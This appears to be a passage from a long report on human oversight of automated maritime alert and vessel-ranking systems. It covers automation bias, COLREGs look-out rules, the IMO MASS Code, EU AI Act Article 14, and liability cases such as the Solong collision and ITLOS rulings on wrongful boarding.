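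The Berkman Klein Center's *The False Comfort of Human Oversight as an Antidote to A.I. Harm* (2021) quotes an article in which Green warns against relying even on "meaningful" human involvement. In the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025), he also makes the practical objection that people who review decisions to ban email accounts have tight schedules and many cases.

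Green proposes that institutions be responsible instead. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision and show evidence that people can oversee it as planned. It could then adopt the algorithm only if the public approved that case through a democratic review. For Nordic Warden, this would mean showing that the software is a suitable way to choose which ships to follow, and that the staff at Northwood can catch its errors. Outsiders cannot judge either claim without published accuracy figures.

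However, institutional review cannot establish whether a particular alert is right, so someone still has to decide whether to send a patrol boat. Conditions also change after approval. A detector of AIS silence that worked well near Hormuz in 2025 would have been of little use there during the war a year later. An old approval could then give as much false reassurance as a careless officer's check, unless the agency had to renew it with new evidence.

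If a navy publishes which movements its software fails to detect, it also informs saboteurs. A parliamentary committee could examine the figures in private, which would be less open than Green wants but better than no review. Some of the evidence he asks for does not exist yet, because the trials with navigators and VTS operators did not measure how often professionals follow a wrong alert. Commands could collect this evidence by planting test cases before they rely on a system.

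Green's argument is strongest against using an officer's signature to excuse poor software. It doesn't show that officers' checks are worthless, and his proposal would allow them where evidence supports them. He was writing about government agencies, so on a merchant ship's bridge, a flag state or classification society would have to ask for that evidence.

### Six decisions compared

An alert can lead to decisions ranging from moving a ship up a list to firing on it. The table gives typical conditions, which an emergency can change.

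| Decision | Time available | Can someone undo it? | Harm of a mistake | Chance of an independent check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting a list | Seconds or less per ship | Yes, if someone notices | A threat that nobody looks at | Low for ships near the bottom |
| Watching a ship more closely | Minutes to hours | Yes | Wasted time on a camera, satellite or aircraft | High, because watching produces new evidence |
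| Hailing a ship | Usually minutes | Mostly, though the crew now knows that someone is watching | A distracted crew or a warned smuggler | Fairly high, although the crew can lie |
| Changing course | Seconds to several minutes | Only in part | Delay, collision or grounding | High in clear weather on board, lower from shore |
| Boarding | Often hours or days | No | Injury, or a dispute with another country | High if someone returns to the original evidence |
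| Using force | Seconds under attack, otherwise longer | No | Deaths, possibly of innocent people | Low under attack, otherwise similar to boarding |

Even for the same manoeuvre, a person's ability to check the software can depend on where they are. Lynch (2025), in *Investigating decision-making in human-machine teams*, notes that people who operate uncrewed ships from shore lack the physical cues they would have on board, and so depend more on the technology. A watch officer can feel the ship roll and look out of the window, while a remote operator may have only the same camera and sensors as the software.

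Green's conditions would apply to every row. The other three positions lead to different arrangements:

| Decision | If an officer decides everything | If the machine acts first | If the machine clears routine cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting | Officers would have to read the whole list | Software sorts, and officers can reorder | Software sorts, and officers read the top and a random sample |
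| Watching | An officer requests every extra look | Software turns a camera, and an officer can turn it back | Software handles cameras, and officers decide on aircraft |
| Hailing | An officer makes each call | Software calls, and an officer can take over | Software handles standard reports, and officers handle odd replies |
| Changing course | Software warns, and an officer steers | Software slows or turns within set limits until an officer takes over | Software makes small changes in open water and calls an officer in traffic |
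| Boarding | An officer orders it | There is usually time to ask | No boarding is routine |
| Using force | An officer orders it | Arguable only against an attack seconds away | No use of force is routine |

Sorting and closer watching are good candidates for automation. Officers can't sort thousands of ships by hand, and watching a ship unnecessarily does little harm and may reveal the software's mistake. But sorting needs the institutional review that Green describes more than any other decision in the table does, because no officer will judge most of the ships. If a command audited its boardings but not its rankings, it would check only the few cases that people had already examined.

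The case for automatic hailing depends on urgency. For routine calls, such as asking a ship to confirm its destination, software can leave the operator free for other traffic. In urgent cases, the Swedish VTS operators preferred to make the call themselves. An automatic call could still go out while the operator reaches for the radio, since the operator can follow it with a spoken one.

Changing course is the hardest case. In the 12-minute head-on meeting described earlier, an officer has time to look, call the other ship and turn, so software that turned first would gain nothing and might confuse the other crew. If no one responds as the ships get closer, there is more reason to let the software slow the ship or make a turn that the company has approved for those waters. The company also has to consider nearby ships, because a manoeuvre that is safe for one ship may not be safe if four ships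 running the same software make it at once.

The decision to board should stay with an officer because there is time for a proper check and a mistake is very hard to repair. That alone is not enough, since the commanders in 2026 also had that power. The officer should also know which parts of the case came from software and have a colleague examine the original evidence.

The same holds for force against a suspected smuggler or saboteur. An incoming missile is different because it can leave a crew no time to deliberate. Even then, a crew that keeps the decision may get it wrong, as the crew of the *Vincennes* did with the Iranian airliner. Frizell (2024), who considers how to define levels of autonomy on a warship, expects people to keep certain operational and decision-making functions as automation increases over the next 20 years. Officers can decide in advance which targets and areas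 an automatic defence may engage, when they have time to consider the risk to airliners.

### Officers who seldom decide

All of these arrangements depend on the officer still being able to take over from the machine. An officer who rarely decides unaided may lose that ability, and a new officer may never acquire it. Mariners in the Antwerp survey and the AIM trial feared this.

The experiments on automation failure provide little evidence about skill loss. Their participants took over after minutes or hours, so any drop in performance mostly reflected poor awareness of what was happening. An officer can often recover awareness by looking at the radar and asking questions, but rebuilding lost skill takes practice, and there is no time for that when a ship is heading for a shoal.

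Suppose an officer makes 200 collision-avoidance decisions a year, and software then takes over all but the hardest 5 percent. The officer would make only ten decisions a year, each harder than the previous average. A newcomer would need 20 years to make as many decisions as officers used to make in one year.

Letting the machine clear routine cases is especially hard on newcomers, who learn from those cases what normal traffic looks like. Letting it act first in emergencies takes away practice that officers already rarely get. Even requiring officers to make every decision will not preserve their skill if they always see a recommendation first, because they may get better at judging recommendations without practising how to find the danger themselves.

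A shore command can provide practice with little extra effort by hiding the software's answer until the officer has recorded a first judgement. If it did this for one flag in ten, officers in the earlier example would make about 11 unaided judgements a month. A ship's master can have officers plan manoeuvres without the aid on a clear day in open water, with collision alarms still on. Practice on urgent cases belongs in a simulator. To check whether skills are fading, the organisation could have officers assess comparable sets of recorded traffic every year, some without any software, and compare the results.

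This is a reason not to automate the easy decisions completely. Mistakes in sorting a list or choosing which ship to watch do little immediate harm, so these tasks are the safest to hand to software and also the safest for officers to practise on. Practising takes some time and may lead to a few worse choices. A company that decides against this practice should stop counting the officer's override as a safeguard, and should design the ship to reach a safe state without it.

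## What do shipping and AI rules require of the human?

Rules limit how companies and commands can divide work between officers and software. At sea, the oldest of these limits come from the COLREGs, which date from 1972 and apply to both warships and merchant ships.

### Look-out and doubt

Rule 5 requires every vessel to keep a proper look-out at all times "by sight and hearing as well as by all available means" that suit the conditions. Under Rule 7, officers must use all available means to decide whether there is a risk of collision, and "assumptions shall not be made on the basis of scanty information". An officer who relies on one AIS alert, without checking the radar or looking out of the window, satisfies neither rule. The bridge team of the *Helge Ingstad* made the opposite mistake: they trusted what they saw and used radar and AIS too little.

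If there is any doubt, Rule 7 requires the officer to assume that a risk of collision exists. A single unconfirmed alarm can be enough to create doubt, and the officer must then treat the danger as real until better evidence removes that doubt. The absence of an alarm can't remove doubt raised by another source, such as a light where there should be none. Assuming the risk is real is reasonable even if most collision warnings are false, because a needless turn usually delays the ship by only a few minutes. But the officer needs more than the alert to choose which way to turn, since the AIS signal behind it may be fake.

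Rule 7 also requires a check that needs neither AIS nor satellite navigation. The officer takes repeated compass bearings of the approaching ship and must assume a risk of collision if the bearing does not change appreciably. In the head-on meeting described earlier, the other ship starts six miles ahead and 0.3 miles to one side. Its bearing changes by less than three degrees in the first six minutes, which would hardly rule out a collision. Only six minutes then remain, and because Rule 8 requires avoiding action in ample time, the officer may have to turn before the evidence is complete.

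### How a bridge should announce danger

Separate standards cover the alerts. IMO's *Adoption of Performance Standards for Bridge Alert Management* (2010) recommends common rules for the central alert panels that shipyards have installed on bridges since July 2014. It sorts alerts into four priorities.

| Priority | When it applies | What the equipment does |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency alarm | Immediate danger to life or to the ship | Follows a separate code on alerts |
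| Alarm | The crew must pay attention and act at once | Sounds until someone acknowledges it or the danger ends; if merely silenced, it normally restarts after 30 seconds |
| Warning | Not yet hazardous, but may become so | Sounds briefly, then repeats or becomes an alarm within five minutes if nobody acknowledges it |
| Caution | Something out of the ordinary | Shows a steady light and needs no acknowledgement |

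These priorities reflect how urgent the danger would be if the alert were right, not how often such alerts are right. A collision alarm that is false nine times in ten can therefore have the same priority as one that is nearly always right.

The standard does direct officers to some of the evidence. A collision or grounding alert should sound only at the equipment that raised it, because the officer needs the information displayed there to judge the danger. An explanation of an alert should be available on request. Officers can acknowledge alarms and warnings only one at a time, so they cannot clear a full screen with one button, but they can temporarily silence all the sounds at once.

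Repeating an unanswered warning could have helped on the *Royal Majesty*, whose GPS receiver chirped for one second when it lost the satellites. If that message had counted as a warning under the 2010 standard, it would have sounded again or become an alarm within five minutes unless somebody acknowledged it. But an officer can acknowledge a warning without understanding it, and the equipment then treats it as dealt with, even if the officer was wrong to dismiss it.

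IMO's Assembly adopted a new Code on Alerts and Indicators at its session of 24 November to 3 December 2025, according to Lloyd's Register's *Assembly 34 summary report*. It replaces IMO's 2009 code for alerts on board ships, which the 2010 standard relies on for handling emergency alarms. The Council of the EU (2025) backed the replacement before the vote.

### A human master in every mode

IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026) covers ships that steer themselves or take commands from shore. IMO's Maritime Safety Committee adopted the Code in May 2026, and it took effect on 1 July. It provides that a human master should be responsible for the ship in every mode of operation and have the means to intervene. The master may work from a remote operations centre on land, but should be on board if anyone else is. Several masters can take turns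 during a voyage, but only one is responsible at any moment.

The Code also calls for the crew and remote operators who manage the ship to be able to understand the system's outputs, verify its decisions "as appropriate", and override it if required. They should have "ample time and sufficient information" to understand the situation before they take control.

The Code does not define "ample", and the takeover times that Christensen and colleagues cite range from about 20 seconds to minutes. The flag state, the country where the ship is registered, must decide how much time is enough when it approves a design. Under the Code, operators should also be ready at all times to take over autonomous functions "without risk to the outcome of the task". The experiments on automation failure suggest that few people could do this reliably, especially after the software has made every decision for hours.

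An override should be simple to operate, independent of the system it controls, and immediate in its effect. This independence protects against software that has crashed or fails to release the helm, but it does not help an operator find out whether the software is wrong. For fires, the Code calls for independent means of detection and confirmation, so that one faulty sensor cannot both report a fire and confirm it. The chapter on navigation has no equivalent, so an operator ashore could check a manoeuvre using the same camera image and satellite position that misled the software.

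The Code gives the master the final decision on the voyage plan. Navigation software should not be able to use a plan, or any change to it, until the master has checked and approved it, but collision avoidance may be fully autonomous if it complies with the COLREGs. This difference broadly fits the argument for letting a machine act first only when time is short, since a master can study a voyage plan for hours. However, the Code does not limit autonomous manoeuvres to emergencies, so a flag state could approve software that turns the ship while the operator still has ten minutes to consider the encounter.

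### Alerts from several ships

A remote operator may be responsible for more than one ship, and the Code adapts the bridge alert rules to this. A workstation that receives alerts from several ships should sort them by ship and let the operator pass the alerts for selected ships to another workstation. An abnormal situation that affects more than one ship should count as an alarm. Satellite spoofing that affects several ships would qualify, so operators should receive a high-priority alert about it, provided that the software recognises it as a single event.

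Under the Code, each alert should give the operator enough information to understand the consequences and choose a response. Designers should also keep the number of alerts low, preferably with no more than one for each situation, but the Code sets no maximum. At the open-sea rate that Schliemann-Haug recorded, an operator ashore with three ships would receive 28.5 alarms an hour, about as many as one bridge crew dealt with in confined waters. A flag state may need to review its approval when a remote centre takes on a second ship, and that would be the natural time to measure the alert load.

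Systems should keep their data for at least 30 days, in enough detail to reconstruct both the operators' actions and the software's decisions. Investigators can request these records, and 30 days is probably long enough for someone to secure them after a collision. It is short for measuring how well operators check alerts, because a centre with few serious events might need a year of cases, and for finding omission errors, which may come to light only long after the voyage. A company that wanted to use the data for either purpose would have to keep them longer.

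### How far the MASS Code reaches

For now, the Code is voluntary, and nearly all its provisions use "should". It covers cargo ships within the general scope of SOLAS, the main treaty on safety at sea, when a flag state considers the existing rules insufficient for their autonomous or remote functions. IMO invites governments to apply it to cargo ships under 500 gross tonnage as far as practicable. It does not apply to warships or other government ships on non-commercial service, which excludes most coastguard vessels.

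Many ordinary ships with advanced alert software are probably outside the MASS Code too. According to its preamble, enhanced automation does not by itself make a ship a MASS. The technology must be autonomous or remotely operated, and must add to or replace what the crew would otherwise do. However, the Code defines "autonomous" as determining control actions without human intervention, and "control action" includes gathering and analysing information as well as deciding and acting. Read literally, that could include software that only computes which ship is dangerous. Flag states will have to decide which systems count, and they are unlikely to include a manoeuvring aid that leaves the helm to the officer.

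In *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, Friedman (2026) sees a contradiction between defining autonomy as the absence of human intervention and requiring human oversight throughout. She questions whether any function could be completely autonomous in practice. She worked from an advanced draft, but the adopted text has the same tension. The tension is less serious if a function can run without intervention most of the time while a person remains able to intervene, though keeping that person prepared is a harder problem.

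da Luz, in *The IMO MASS Code, Flag-State Duties and the Architecture of Control*, emphasises that the Code assigns operational responsibility, the duty to run the ship safely, and leaves liability to other law. He also warns that a master may have the duty without the information, time or authority to carry it out. His reading of the requirement that software be explainable is a practical one. Operators need not be able to reconstruct every computation, provided that they can judge whether an output is reliable in the conditions for which the system was designed. For a collision alert, this would mean knowing which sensors it used and whether they work in fog, for instance.

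The voluntary period is meant to test these arrangements. IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026) schedules work on a binding code for 2028, adoption by 1 July 2030 and entry into force on 1 January 2032. Before that, the Maritime Safety Committee has to design an "experience-building phase" to collect evidence from ships that use the voluntary Code. It plans to re-establish a working group for this at its December 2026 session. The session is scheduled for 14 to 18 December (IMO, *112th session of the Maritime Safety Committee*, 2026), so it had no outcome as of early December.

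Da Luz argues that the committee should collect more than a count of voyages without accidents. He proposes tests of poor connections, competing alerts from several ships, software updates that change who does what, and attempts to override the system under time pressure. He expects near misses and failed interventions, which accident reports mostly leave out, to be more informative than routine voyages. The committee could also plant wrong recommendations to measure how often operators accept them.

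### The EU's rule on automation bias

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires companies that supply high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the Act names and describes as the tendency to rely on the output automatically or too much. Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and generally to keep the system's logs for at least six months.

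Awareness is probably the weakest of these safeguards. Teaching students about automation bias did not reduce omission errors in Skitka's experiment, and the navigators with shared routes broke the COLREGs even though they recognised the risk of over-reliance. A coastguard that lectured its officers on automation bias would meet one part of Article 14 but do little to prevent missed ships. Giving officers access to separate evidence, and time to use it, would do more.

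The Act is stricter about systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm such an identification before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this for police and border authorities. There is no such rule for identifying ships.

Two exclusions put much maritime AI outside Article 14 of the EU AI Act. One covers AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever uses it. If a naval command used AI to rank tankers only to protect undersea cables from sabotage, that use would normally fall outside the Act. If a coastguard used the same software to look for smugglers, the exclusion would not apply to that use.

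The other exclusion concerns equipment on ships. The EU's Marine Equipment Directive governs the approval of items such as radars and electronic charts for EU-flagged ships, and Article 14 does not apply directly to this equipment. Instead, the European Commission must take the AI Act's requirements into account when it adopts technical standards under the directive. Officers may eventually benefit from Article 14, but only if the Commission writes or revises those standards. Some advisory tools may not need approval under the directive, because no international convention requires ships to carry them.

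The simplest alert systems may not count as AI. The Act defines AI as software that infers from its input how to produce an output, and its preamble excludes systems that only execute rules written by people. A zone alarm or a closest-approach calculation is probably outside that definition, and the rule-based alerts in EMSA's service may be too, although officers can over-rely on such alerts as easily as on AI.

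### When surveillance of ships is high-risk

Software that watches ships from shore is more likely to count as high-risk under the Act if it assesses people rather than ships. The Act lists high-risk uses in policing and border control, but nearly all of them refer to "natural persons", meaning human beings rather than companies or objects.

| System | Does Article 14 cover it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
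| Camera software that detects people in boats for border control | Yes | The Act lists the detection of people for this purpose |
| Police software that rates a crew member's risk of offending | Yes, if lawful | The Act lists such assessments, and bans those based on profiling alone |
| Ranking of ships by track, flag and port calls | Usually not | It assesses ships, not people |
| Collision or congestion alerts in a VTS centre | Probably not | The traffic category covers only roads |
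| A cable company's alerts about approaching ships | Arguable | The Act lists some software that protects digital networks and electricity supply |

Some systems are hard to classify. For example, software might flag a small boat because boats of that size on that route often carry migrants. The software detects a boat, but border guards want to know about the people in it. The text does not clearly settle whether such a system is high-risk, though a cautious authority would treat it as high-risk. A system that ranks ships could also be high-risk if it used the criminal record of an individual owner or captain, because it would then assess a person as well as a ship.

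A system on the high-risk list can also be exempt from most of the duties if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it only prepares material for a human assessment. A supplier might claim this exemption for a ranking because an officer makes the final decision, but that would be a poor argument where officers have time to check only the top of the list. The exemption does not apply to systems that profile people.

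None of these duties applies yet. An amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as border control, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The Act as adopted in 2024 also gave public authorities until August 2030 to make older high-risk systems comply. A border agency that already uses such software may therefore have several years before it must follow Article 14.

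### Fewer rules for the shore

International standards for a ship's bridge cover how an alert sounds, what information accompanies it and what happens if nobody responds. Standards for shore centres cover much less. The MASS Code covers remote centres that operate ships, but treats a VTS as a "third party" that deals with the ship from outside. IMO's 2021 guidelines for VTS mainly concern the purpose of these centres, the duties of those who run them and the training of operators, and don't set out a system for handling automated alerts like the one for bridges. *Codes on Alerts and Indicators*, a dictionary entry from IALA, the international body that publishes guidance for VTS, takes its alert priorities from IMO's 2009 code for ships.

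Those priorities do not transfer easily to shore monitoring. A bridge alarm concerns immediate danger to the officer's own ship, while a shore operator may see dozens of ships in different kinds of trouble. A high priority is also not enough to decide which ship to investigate when a command has one patrol boat. To choose, officers need to know how likely each alert is to be right and how much harm a mistake would do.

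Vessel ranking has the fewest specific rules. The AI Act does not apply to ranking software that a navy uses exclusively for defence, and software that a coastguard uses to assess only ships is usually not high-risk under the Act. The MASS Code does not cover ranking software because it ranks other people's ships and does not operate one. None of these instruments gives an officer who works from the ranking a right to an explanation, a minimum time for checks or a record of what the software left out. National law, data protection rules and military orders may provide some of this, but they vary between countries, and military rules are often secret.

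The law limits what officers can do with an alert. On the high seas, the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea generally lets a warship board a foreign merchant ship without consent only if there is "reasonable ground for suspecting" one of a few things, such as piracy or a lack of nationality. Carrying weapons parts is not on that list, so a boarding for that reason needs another legal basis, such as the flag state's consent. The convention does not define reasonable ground as a probability. An alert that is right 8 percent of the time might justify a closer look, but an officer would have difficulty defending a boarding based on it alone.

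Shore authorities could adopt some of the ship rules without waiting for a legislature. A command could require its ranking software to explain a score on request and keep records of both flagged and unflagged ships. It could also adapt the MASS Code's rule for fires by requiring a second, independent source to confirm that a ship is suspicious before anyone boards.

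## Who answers in law when an officer approves a machine's recommendation?

The MASS Code and the AI Act give duties to people who work with automated systems, but they do not settle who must pay for damage or go to prison when an officer approves a wrong recommendation. Software cannot be a defendant, so claimants and prosecutors turn to the people and organisations around it. They have to prove different things against different parties, and the defence that a machine recommended the action helps some parties more than others.

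| Party | What the other side usually has to prove | Does the machine's advice help the defence? |
|---|---|---|
| Approving officer | Carelessness that caused the harm; for a serious crime, usually much more | It helps if the software had a good record and nothing contradicted it, and hurts if the officer ignored contrary evidence |
| Commander or master | A failure of their own, such as a bad order or a poor look-out | Not much, if they had time to ask what the advice rested on |
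| Employer or shipowner | Fault by a member of staff at work, or by the company itself | Seldom, because the officer's fault is usually enough; if the company knew the software was faulty, the advice hurts |
| State that boards a foreign ship | That the suspicion was unfounded and the ship suffered a loss | It may help to justify the boarding, but the state still has to compensate |
| Software maker | A defect that caused the harm, or a breach of contract or of a duty of care | Clear warnings about errors can help; a promise that officers need not check can hurt |

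National law varies, especially on whether anyone can sue a public officer personally. Where a claim is possible, a court will normally compare the officer with a reasonably competent one in the same position. The officer's defence would be stronger if a log showed that they opened the radar picture before approving the alert, and weaker if it showed that they approved it after four seconds.

### The master of the *Solong*

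A criminal conviction requires far more than a wrong decision about an alert. On 10 March 2025 the container ship *Solong* sailed at 16 knots into the *Stena Immaculate*, a tanker anchored off the Humber estuary and carrying more than 220,000 barrels of jet fuel. The collision killed Mark Pernia, a seaman at the *Solong*'s bow. In February 2026 a jury convicted the ship's master, Vladimir Motin, of gross negligence manslaughter. In *R v Vladimir Motin*, Baker (2026) sentenced him to six years in prison.

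For this offence, prosecutors in England must prove that the defendant owed the victim a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach created a serious and obvious risk of death and caused the death. The breach must also be bad enough to count as a crime. The Crown Prosecution Service described Motin's conduct as "truly, exceptionally bad negligence".

Motin partly blamed the equipment. He said he had seen the tanker and tried to switch from autopilot to manual steering, but the ship did not respond. He also said he had misread the stickers beside the two buttons, which showed a robot's head for autopilot and a ship's wheel for manual. In a separate ruling on the facts, Baker called this confusion a lie, since Motin had sailed with the stickers for months without difficulty. He thought it more likely that Motin had kept no proper look-out for about 47 minutes and never noticed the tanker,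 although the ship's radar had picked it up about 37 minutes before the collision.

The judge considered Motin's own account worse than the failure to look out. A master who sees a tanker ahead and believes he has lost steering can still stop the engine and sound the general alarm. Baker found that the alarm alone would surely have saved Pernia.

The court also heard about the bridge navigational watch alarm, which Motin had switched off, according to gCaptain's *Guilty verdict ends 11-month legal saga following catastrophic ship collision*. The alarm sounds if the officer on watch does not respond at set intervals, and is meant to ensure that someone is awake on the bridge. Baker found that Motin routinely sailed with it off, knowingly breaching the SOLAS treaty, and therefore gave him much less credit for his previously good record. But he made no finding that the alarm would have prevented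 the collision, and said that it would be speculative to suggest so. His caution makes sense, because Motin was on the bridge, and an officer can reset a watch alarm every few minutes without looking at the ship ahead.

Motin received no bad advice from software. If a collision-avoidance system had shown that the way was clear, he could have argued that his negligence was less extreme, but the jury would still have wanted to know why he had not looked out of the window in 47 minutes. The case is more useful as a warning about switching off safeguards, because doing so counted against him even though nobody could show that the safeguard would have made a difference.

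A ship's pilot is a closer human parallel to automated advice, since pilots advise captains in local waters and captains normally have good reason to follow that advice. In October 2026, The Maritime Executive's *Swedish Court Finds Captain and Pilot Negligent in Summer Boating Accident* reported that a court in Gothenburg had found both the captain of the cargo ship *Misje Verde* and the pilot on board guilty of negligence, so having an expert beside him did not protect the captain. If the adviser had been software, the captain would have been the only one of the two the court could convict.

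### Collision claims against the shipowner

Most people who suffer a loss in a collision want compensation, and the shipowner or its insurer is most likely to have the money to pay it. Many shipping nations apply the Collision Convention of 1910, which divides liability between ships in proportion to their fault. A claimant has to prove that the crew navigated badly, but not that the owner personally did anything wrong.

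Suppose ship A makes a wrong turn that its manoeuvring aid recommended and hits ship B, which was going too fast. A suffers $10 million in damage and B suffers $4 million. A court finds A 70 percent to blame and B 30 percent. A's owner can recover 30 percent of $10 million, or $3 million, from B's owner, who can recover 70 percent of $4 million, or $2.8 million, in return. B's owner pays the difference of $200,000, so A's owner bears $9.8 million of the total loss and B's owner bears $4.2 million.

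The court assigns no share of the liability to the manoeuvring aid. The aid's advice matters only if the court thinks that following it made A's officer less blameworthy, in which case A's 70 percent might fall a little. Under the 1910 convention, a ship likewise remains liable for a pilot's mistake, even where the law required it to take the pilot. Under Rule 2 of the COLREGs, nothing in the rules excuses an owner, master or crew who neglect the precautions that ordinary seamanship requires. A's owner may try to recover its loss from the maker of the aid in a separate claim, usually under a contract.

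Shipowners can normally limit what they pay to an amount based on the ship's size. Under the main treaty on limitation, a claimant can recover more only by proving that the owner personally intended the loss, or acted recklessly and knew that such a loss would probably result. A watch officer's approval of a bad recommendation would not meet that test. A company would be at more risk of losing the limit if its directors left the aid running knowing that it had repeatedly turned ships into danger.

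Evidence may disappear before anyone brings a claim. The 1910 convention generally allows two years to bring one, but under the MASS Code systems should keep their data for at least 30 days. The owner of the other ship should therefore demand the logs at once. The Code may also affect such claims even while it is voluntary. Da Luz expects practice under it to shape what governments and the industry treat as reasonable, and a court could then measure an owner's conduct against it.

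### Stopping a foreign ship

Different rules apply when an alert leads a coastguard or navy to board a ship. Beyond a state's territorial waters, ships of every nation have freedom of navigation, and normally only the flag state may interfere with them. The exception mentioned earlier is in Article 110 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which allows a warship, or another authorised and clearly marked government ship, to board a foreign ship when there is "reasonable ground for suspecting" one of five things. These are piracy, slave trading, illegal broadcasting, a lack of nationality, and flying a foreign flag while having the warship's own nationality, so damage to a cable is not a ground for boarding under this article.

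The convention has three provisions on paying for mistakes.

| Provision | What the state did | What it needed | When it has to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 110(3) | Boarded a ship to check a suspicion | Reasonable ground for suspecting | The suspicion proves unfounded and the ship did nothing to justify it |
| Article 106 | Seized a ship on suspicion of piracy | Adequate grounds | It lacked adequate grounds |
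| Article 111(8) | Chased a ship and stopped it outside territorial waters for breaking coastal laws | Good reason to believe in the offence, a signal to stop and an unbroken chase | The circumstances did not justify the chase |

Article 110(3) is the most important for automated alerts because it does not depend on fault. A state can have a reasonable suspicion, board the ship politely, find nothing and still owe compensation. The quality of its software does not change that duty, but it does affect how often the state has to pay. In the earlier example, the software flagged 100 innocent ships a month. If a coastguard had grounds to board all of them and did so, and each ship lost $50,000, the state would owe $5 million a month. A careful officer who approved only 10 of the false alerts would reduce that to $500,000.

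The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS) explained how compensation works in *M/V “Saiga” (No. 2)* (1999). The case concerned a tanker from Saint Vincent and the Grenadines that sold fuel to fishing boats off Guinea. Guinean patrol boats chased the tanker and arrested it in October 1997 for breaking customs law. The tribunal found several things wrong with the chase. When Guinea's authorities ordered the operation, they had "no more than a suspicion" that a tanker had broken the law. They gave no proper signal to stop before the chase began, and they interrupted it by recalling a patrol boat.

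Guinea also had no right to apply its customs laws where the *Saiga* had been selling fuel. Even an alert that correctly identified the tanker, its position and its customers would not have made the arrest lawful. An officer who approves a boarding therefore has to check both whether the alert is accurate and whether the facts it reports would justify a boarding.

The tribunal also found that the Guinean officers had used excessive force. They fired live ammunition without warning at a slow, heavily laden tanker, and fired again after boarding, severely injuring two people. International law requires officers to avoid force as far as possible, and a high risk score would not have excused them.

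Guinea had to pay $2,123,357 plus interest. The largest item was $875,256 for the fuel it had unloaded from the ship, and $650,250 covered lost charter income. ITLOS held that compensation should cover everyone "involved or interested" in the ship's operation, so the flag state could claim for the crew and the cargo's owner as well as the shipowner. The flag state could not recover the cost of its own officials' time.

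### Can a risk score be a reasonable ground?

*The M/T “Heroic Idun” (No. 2) Case* (2026), decided by a special chamber of ITLOS in May, concerned a state that acted on somebody else's unchecked warning. ITLOS has not yet ruled on a boarding that rested on a risk score, but this case raises similar questions. It began with WhatsApp messages from Nigeria asking Equatorial Guinea to arrest a supertanker, the *Heroic Idun*. The messages accused the tanker of trying to load oil without permission and of raising a false alarm about pirates. About 60 hours later, an Equatoguinean naval vessel intercepted it and made it sail to port. Equatorial Guinea later defended this as action against piracy.

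The chamber rejected the defence. Stealing oil is not piracy, which involves violence, detention or plunder directed at another ship. Equatorial Guinea argued that the tanker might have been supplying pirates with fuel. The chamber in effect applied a base rate, replying that pirates in the region mainly use fishing boats for this and only occasionally larger ships that they have hijacked. It added that nobody had suggested this tanker had been hijacked. The chamber also noted that Equatorial Guinea had made no inquiries in the 60 hours.

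The judgment distinguishes boarding from seizure. Seizing a ship for piracy requires "sufficient corroboration" of the suspicion, but not conclusive proof. Boarding interferes less with the ship and has a lower standard. Officers can usually board first, check the papers, and go further only if the suspicion remains.

This lower standard is the best argument for letting a score justify a boarding. A visit is meant to find out whether a suspicion is true, so requiring proof beforehand would defeat its purpose. Article 110 does not exclude evidence from software, and officers have long acted on tips whose accuracy nobody had measured. A score with a known accuracy record could be better evidence than a tip. If a detector of ships without nationality had been right in half of its last 200 alerts, ignoring the next alert would be harder to defend than acting on it.

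The arguments against relying on the score alone are stronger. The score may combine AIS silence, a poor safety record and an owner with links to sanctions, none of which is a ground for boarding under Article 110. In that case, even a very high score would not indicate piracy or a lack of nationality. The chamber held that the exception for pirate ships must be strictly construed, and that a party relying on an exception generally has to prove that it applies. A state would have difficulty proving this with only a score of 87 out of 100.

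The time available to check also matters. The *Heroic Idun* was not fleeing, and Equatorial Guinea could have telephoned the flag state. A score might be enough to send a ship to investigate, or to hail the vessel and ask for its registration number, since neither requires a ground under Article 110. Before a boarding, the officer should be able to name the facts behind the score and connect them to one of the grounds listed in that article. Those facts could amount to a reasonable ground even if software found them, but the score alone probably would not, at least when there is time to check.

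Wrongly detaining a ship has become expensive. The items listed in ITLOS's *Special Chamber Delivers Its Judgment* (2026) add up to about $12.1 million and €2 million before interest, for a detention of 92 days. They include $5.9 million for lost hire and nearly $4.2 million for the suffering of the crew. The award is the highest the tribunal has made, according to *Landmark ITLOS judgment in the M/T Heroic Idun (No. 2) case* by Reed Smith, the law firm that acted for the winning side.

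### When the score is already the decision

A software supplier may reply that its system only produces scores and that officers make the decisions. SCHUFA, a German agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts, used that defence in a dispute that the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on in CJEU (2023). After a lender turned a woman down, she asked SCHUFA to explain her score. It described its methods in broad terms but kept the details secret, and said that its customers made the actual decisions.

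EU data protection law generally forbids decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. The court held that a credit score can itself be such a decision, even though a bank acts on it afterwards, if the bank "draws strongly" on the score. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to a refusal in almost all cases.

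The judges worried that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the agency would not have to explain the score and the bank could not, because it did not know how the agency had calculated it. Under the ruling, calculating such a score is itself forbidden unless a contract makes it necessary, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person explicitly consents.

The ruling concerns personal data, so it applies to ships only by analogy. It gives a shipping company no right to an explanation of a tanker's score. Even an individual captain's score might fall outside the ruling, because a separate EU directive covers data that police use to prevent crime.

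The analogy still helps judge whether an officer made a decision. If a command boards every ship with more than 90 points, the score determines the decision, even if an officer signs the order. The careful officer in the earlier example rejected 84 percent of flags, so the flag did not determine the outcome. Most cases will fall between these two, and the court gave no percentage. The court relied on the German court's description of how banks behaved (Verfassungsblog, 2023). A command would need similar evidence about its own officers, such as how often they depart from the score and what they look at first.

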